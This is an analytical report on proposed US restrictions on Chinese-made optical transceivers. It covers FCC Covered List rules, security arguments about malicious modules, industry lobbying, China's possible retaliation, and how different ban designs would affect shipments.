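The recent bans on foreign-made products allow exemptions, called conditional approvals. The Pentagon grants them, and for some products the Department of Homeland Security does too. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), applicants must give details of their ownership, parts, suppliers, firmware, and current or planned US manufacturing.

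The first approvals for routers came 22 days after the listing, and the first for individual drone makers came after 86 days. Approvals can expire, so a transceiver maker might gain access to the US market for a year or two without knowing whether it would keep that access. Innolight's chances of approval would probably be poor, since the Pentagon identified it as a Chinese military company in June.

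### Why the FCC's component rule misses Innolight

A different FCC rule, already in force, covers parts inside other equipment. The FCC adopted it in July 2026 in order FCC 26-50, and it took effect on 13 October, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The rule denies authorization to a device that contains "logic-bearing" hardware from a company on the Covered List if the FCC would have refused the device had that company made all of it.

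The definition of logic-bearing hardware is broad enough to include transceivers. It covers digital parts with timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, and the DSP in a fast module runs at millions of cycles per second or more. Two of the comments the FCC cites in support of the rule name optical transceivers as examples.

News reports conflict on whether the rule covers optical transceivers. In *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, Levi Li (2026) counted them among the products at risk. In September, Kwon, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the final rule had left them out.

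Each report is partly right, because the rule depends on who made the part. Huawei is on the Covered List, so a new switch containing a Huawei transceiver could not get authorization. Innolight and Eoptolink are not on it, so a switch containing their modules still can. Being on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies does not trigger the rule.

The FCC had also asked whether to adopt a broader ban on parts from any company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, which would have included Innolight. It decided against this, saying there was little evidence to support it and citing the practical difficulties that companies had described, but it kept the question open.

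The first products to fall under the rule contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. In October the FCC blocked US sales of two such products. A module maker that used a HiSilicon chip might lose its authorization in the same way, even if the maker itself was not on the list.

### Other US measures

The draft ban is one of several steps that the US government has taken or considered:

| Measure | Status | What it does to Chinese transceivers |
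|---|---|---|
| Tariffs of 2025 | Transceivers exempted | Adds no duty |
| Commerce Department import restrictions | Shelved after the October 2025 trade truce | Would have restricted Chinese data center equipment |
| Pentagon's 1260H list | Innolight added in June 2026 | Names Innolight as a Chinese military company but does not ban imports |
| Bill on sensitive federal systems | Introduced in September 2026 | Would keep Chinese-made transceivers out of those systems |
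| FCC component rule | In force since 13 October 2026 | Affects parts from companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei |
| FCC ban on new models | Not published | Undecided |

Cignal AI doubts that the FCC's ban will happen, partly because of the exemption and the shelved restrictions. The administration has already chosen once not to make Chinese transceivers more expensive. However, the Commerce Department's plan stopped because of a trade truce, so officials may still consider the equipment unsafe. The Covered List gives them another way to restrict it.

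The 1260H listing does not stop Microsoft or Google from buying Innolight's modules. So far it has mattered mainly because it makes those purchases harder to defend in Congress.

A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the September bill. It would affect only a small part of the market unless it also covered commercial cloud services that the government uses. If it did, cloud companies might have to keep Chinese modules out of some data centers, or out of all of them if separating the equipment proved too difficult.

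### The security case

US officials worry that the Chinese government could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centers, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. The House Select Committee on China has urged the FCC to go ahead with a ban, arguing that a company on the Pentagon's list, such as Innolight, should not be wiring US data centers.

Commenters on the FCC's component rule made a more technical argument. Chris McGuire wrote that programmable parts run their own firmware beneath the main operating system, where an attack is more powerful and harder to detect. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argued that such parts can go unnoticed inside larger systems and that the risks are especially high in data centers. The FCC agreed that antivirus software and similar defenses are generally not designed to find malicious circuits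 in a chip.

These comments are about digital parts in general, from processors to wireless chips. A transceiver can do much less than a processor, which can read and change the data a computer is working on. The FCC's order does not examine how an attack through a transceiver would work.

Cignal AI rejects the security case altogether. It points out that a transceiver only converts signals and cannot store or analyze data. The transceiver also has no management connection to the outside world, because the non-Chinese switch it plugs into controls it. Cloud companies often encrypt the traffic on each link as well.

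### What a malicious module could do

Cignal's reply is convincing on data theft but weaker on disruption.

#### Stealing data

Every bit on a link passes through the module, but the data moves far too fast for the module to store. An 800G module carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. Modules have some memory for firmware and identification, but at that rate a spare megabyte would fill in ten microseconds.

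The module would also have to get the stolen data to the attacker. It has no internet connection, so it would need to insert the data into the traffic it passes to the next switch, in packets that the switch would forward. An ordinary DSP does not read addresses or write new packets, so the attacker would probably need an altered DSP or an extra chip. The DSPs in Innolight's fastest modules come mainly from US companies, and buyers who open sample modules might notice an extra chip.

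Encryption would make theft even harder. If the switch or network card encrypts the traffic before it reaches the module, the module handles only scrambled data. Cignal says hyperscalers do this "in many cases", but doesn't say how often they do it on the networks between GPUs. An unencrypted link could still expose something small and valuable, such as a password, if a module could recognize it.

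#### Installing malware

A module reports its identity and condition to its switch, which can send it commands and new firmware. If the switch's software had a flaw in how it read these reports, a malicious module might be able to exploit it, much as a malicious USB device can attack a laptop.

Cignal's point about management is therefore correct but incomplete. A module cannot contact Beijing by itself, but it plugs into a switch that may be connected to other machines. An attacker would need to find a flaw in a particular company's switch software, which a software update could fix. The switch maker can also limit what information from the module can affect.

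#### Disrupting a data center

Disrupting a link requires much less than reading its data. A module's microcontroller can switch off the laser or change its settings, so malicious firmware could stop a link even if the traffic is encrypted. The firmware would not need an outside signal, because it could be set to act on a certain date or after a certain number of operating hours.

Firmware has caused this kind of failure by accident. In 2019 the server maker HPE warned customers that a firmware fault would make some of its solid-state drives fail after 32,768 hours of use. Drives a customer had installed on the same day could therefore all fail at nearly the same time.

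If a similar failure disabled every Chinese-supplied module in a 100,000-GPU AI cluster, and those made up 70% of its 350,000 modules, the operator would have to replace 245,000. At five minutes per module, 100 technicians working continuously would need about eight and a half days. Finding that many spare modules during a shortage would be harder. If technicians could restore the modules by reloading their firmware, the cluster might recover much sooner.

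An attack like this would also ruin the supplier. Innolight earns most of its revenue in the US, and no US company would buy from it again. Chinese officials might accept that loss in a war, but they probably wouldn't in an ordinary trade dispute.

#### Documented cases

There appears to be no public case of a Chinese supplier using a transceiver to spy on or disrupt a data center. Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban* also reports no public case of data theft, though this is weak evidence because Fusion is a parts distributor. Advocates of a ban would have good reason to publicize a confirmed case, but a hidden attack might go unnoticed for years.

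The closest example in the FCC's order is AcidRain, malware that wiped satellite modems in 2022. It shows how much damage an attack on network hardware can do. But the attackers reached those modems through the operator's management network, and a transceiver has no such connection of its own.

#### Controlling the firmware

If malicious firmware is the main danger, a buyer could reduce it without changing suppliers. The buyer could inspect the firmware, test updates before installing them, and require modules to reject any update the buyer has not digitally signed. It could also use at least two suppliers in each part of a network, so that one supplier's modules could not bring down the whole cluster.

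The FCC has asked for comments on a related idea from Eagle Electronics, a US module company. Eagle wants the FCC to stop treating a device as foreign when a US company has sole control over its design and firmware updates and arranges independent security testing. As written, that exception would not help Innolight, because it covers devices that a foreign company designed but no longer controls. Firmware controls would also not catch a malicious circuit hidden in a chip.

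### The Huawei comparison and the risk of dependence

Reuters reported that China hawks in the administration want to avoid another Huawei, whose equipment became deeply embedded in US telecom networks before the government acted. Cignal AI counters that US companies installed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment in total, far less than they now spend on Chinese transceivers.

That small figure may help the hawks' argument. Congress provided about $1.9 billion to help small telecom companies replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site Guancha. The two sums cover different equipment, but they suggest that removing equipment can cost several times as much as buying it. Transceivers are easier to remove because a technician can unplug one in minutes, and data centers replace many of them anyway when they move to faster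 networks.

The US government could also justify a ban without showing that the modules are dangerous. Its July findings on inverters and robots treated reliance on foreign production as a risk in itself, separate from cyberattacks. The same reasoning could apply to transceivers, since China could withhold them in a crisis, and Cignal's technical arguments do not address that risk.

An immediate ban, however, would cause the shortage that the government fears. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that Coherent and Lumentum make competing technology but cannot yet replace Chinese suppliers at scale. A ban makes more sense if it gives other suppliers time to grow.

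### Lobbying against the ban

US technology companies oppose the ban because it could cause a shortage. On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group, sent the FCC a letter asking it not to put transceivers on the Covered List. The group warned that supply disruptions could slow data center construction and weaken US leadership in AI.

Within weeks of the August report, Microsoft and a few other companies met White House science and national security officials to warn them about the supply problems a ban would cause, according to AsiaOne. The research firm Cleanview counts 35 Microsoft data centers under construction in the US and another 134 planned, so the company would be among those most affected. Microsoft declined to comment on the meeting.

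ITI's John Miller told Reuters that a ban could nearly halt data center construction. That would be plausible if the US suddenly stopped all imports from Chinese suppliers, which provide roughly 70% of the fast modules US buyers use. His warning is much less plausible for the ban Reuters described, which would allow existing models, and even less so for one that started at 3.2T. The industry's warnings may have helped persuade officials to consider that higher threshold.

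Other groups object to the FCC's practice of banning products based on where they are made. Project DISCO, a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that equipment from a factory in an allied country does not pose the same risk as equipment from China. The association estimates that the FCC's recent restrictions of this kind could cost US companies and consumers $4.4 billion over five years.

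The cost could be higher for transceivers alone. US buyers need about 29 million fast modules a year. If the usual price were $400 and US-made modules cost 25% more, as the vendor quoted by Fierce Network expected, buyers would pay an extra $2.9 billion each year. But US factories make too few modules for buyers to spend that much soon.

### Beijing's response

China has threatened to retaliate without specifying how. After the August report, the Chinese embassy in Washington promised "all necessary measures" if US action materially harmed China's interests. In a milder statement in November, it accused the US of stretching the idea of national security and said China would protect its companies' rights.

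On 30 July, before Reuters reported the transceiver plan, China's Ministry of Commerce criticized the addition of inverters and robots to the FCC's Covered List and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026). A transceiver ban would hurt China more than those listings, because Innolight and Eoptolink depend heavily on US customers. China could respond by delaying export permits for indium phosphide, which US laser makers need.

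A 3.2T threshold would make severe retaliation less likely at first, because Chinese suppliers would lose no current sales and China would put those sales at risk if it cut off materials. But Innolight would still expect its US business to shrink, so the Chinese government might prefer to retaliate while its suppliers still had most of the market.

### One shipment under three kinds of ban

Suppose Innolight assembles a batch of modules in Thailand for a US cloud company. The modules contain Marvell DSPs and Lumentum lasers and carry the TeraHop brand. Whether they could enter the US would depend on how the government wrote the ban:

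| Type of ban | 1.6T model authorized before the ban | New version of the 1.6T model | First 3.2T model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner: Chinese suppliers | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| By factory location: made in China | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| By factory location: made outside the US | Allowed | Blocked without an approval | Blocked without an approval |
| By speed: Chinese suppliers, from 3.2T | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

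The table assumes that the government does not later stop imports of older models.

#### A ban by owner

If the FCC added Innolight to the Covered List, the listing would apply even to transceivers made in its Thai factory. It would also apply to those sold under the TeraHop brand, because a listing extends to the named company's subsidiaries and affiliates.

Cignal AI asks what would happen if Cisco put its own label on an Innolight module. Under the FCC's current guidance, the ban would probably still apply. The FCC counts a company as a producer of a device if it had substantial control over a major stage such as design, manufacturing or assembly, and a device can have more than one producer. Innolight controls several of these stages regardless of the label.

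Coherent and AOI could keep shipping from their factories in China, since neither company is Chinese. That would work against the government's aim if it wanted to reduce dependence on production in China, but it would protect some of the supply from non-Chinese companies.

Naming Innolight would also bring its modules under the component rule. TrendForce, in a note published by I-Connect007, considers this more important than whether the modules themselves can enter the US. A switch maker might be unable to get authorization for a new switch sold with Innolight modules inside. Buying the switch and modules separately might avoid the problem, except when the optical engines are built into the switch.

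Chinese suppliers sell roughly 20 million fast modules a year to US buyers, and a ban on all of them would reduce that supply gradually, as sales moved to new or revised models. If half of the remaining sales moved each year, a ban at the start of 2027 would block about half of the 20 million by the end of that year and three-quarters by the end of 2028. Non-Chinese suppliers will probably need until 2029 or later to replace that many modules. The shortage would be smaller if buyers stocked up on older models or Innolight delayed revisions.

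#### A ban by factory location

A ban on modules made in China would let the Thai shipment through but stop modules from Innolight's factories in Suzhou, along with some of Coherent's and AOI's. Innolight could move more of its production for the US to Thailand, so the ban would probably hurt smaller Chinese suppliers without factories abroad much more than the market leader. Cignal thinks such a rule would be easy to get around. Customers would still have to approve the moved production lines, which takes time.

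The FCC's recent listings cover products made anywhere outside the US, regardless of who owns the factory, and Arnold & Porter expects a transceiver listing to do the same. That would block new models from Innolight's Thai factory and from Fabrinet's, where Nvidia gets many of its modules.

Even a module assembled in Texas might count as foreign. The test used for inverters and robots generally requires a product to be made in the US, with US parts accounting for more than 65% of its cost. If a foreign-made DSP made up a quarter of a module's cost, US parts would have to account for more than 65 of the remaining 75 percentage points. Morrison Foerster notes that off-the-shelf commercial products may qualify in another way, which could help some transceivers.

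Because so few modules are made in the US, the ban's severity would depend on conditional approvals. Officials could approve Fabrinet and Coherent and refuse Innolight, which would make a ban based on where modules are made work much like one based on who owns the manufacturer. Approvals would have to come quickly to avoid a shortage, and companies with foreign factories would probably have to promise to move some production to the US.

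#### A ban starting at 3.2T

If the FCC set a speed threshold, it would still have to define "Chinese". The table assumes a ban based on who owns the manufacturer. If the rule applied only to modules made in China, Innolight could still ship even its 3.2T modules to the US from Thailand.

A ban based on ownership would not affect the current shipment or later versions of the same 1.6T module. Innolight's 2.4T project with Google would also fall below the threshold. The ban would cover Innolight's 3.2T modules, but data centers will not install such modules widely until 2029, according to the Morgan Stanley note cited by AsiaOne.

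The ban would start to affect buyers earlier than that. Developing and approving a module with a supplier can take 11 to 20 months, so cloud companies will have to choose many of their 3.2T suppliers in 2027. If they expected a ban, they would give that work to Coherent, Fabrinet or another non-Chinese company. Innolight would lose the early orders and practice that helped it take the lead in previous generations.

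Buyers could get around the threshold for a while by using two 1.6T modules instead of one 3.2T module, but they would need twice as many slots and fibers. They would also remain dependent on Chinese suppliers for 800G and 1.6T modules, which would still make up most of their purchases in 2028.

The 3.2T threshold is hard to explain by a fear of sabotage, because 1.6T modules also have a microcontroller and firmware that could switch off the laser. If officials believed Chinese modules were dangerous now, they would have little reason to allow millions more of them until 2028. The ban makes more sense as industrial policy, since it would reserve US orders for the new generation of modules for other suppliers while they build the factories to fill them.
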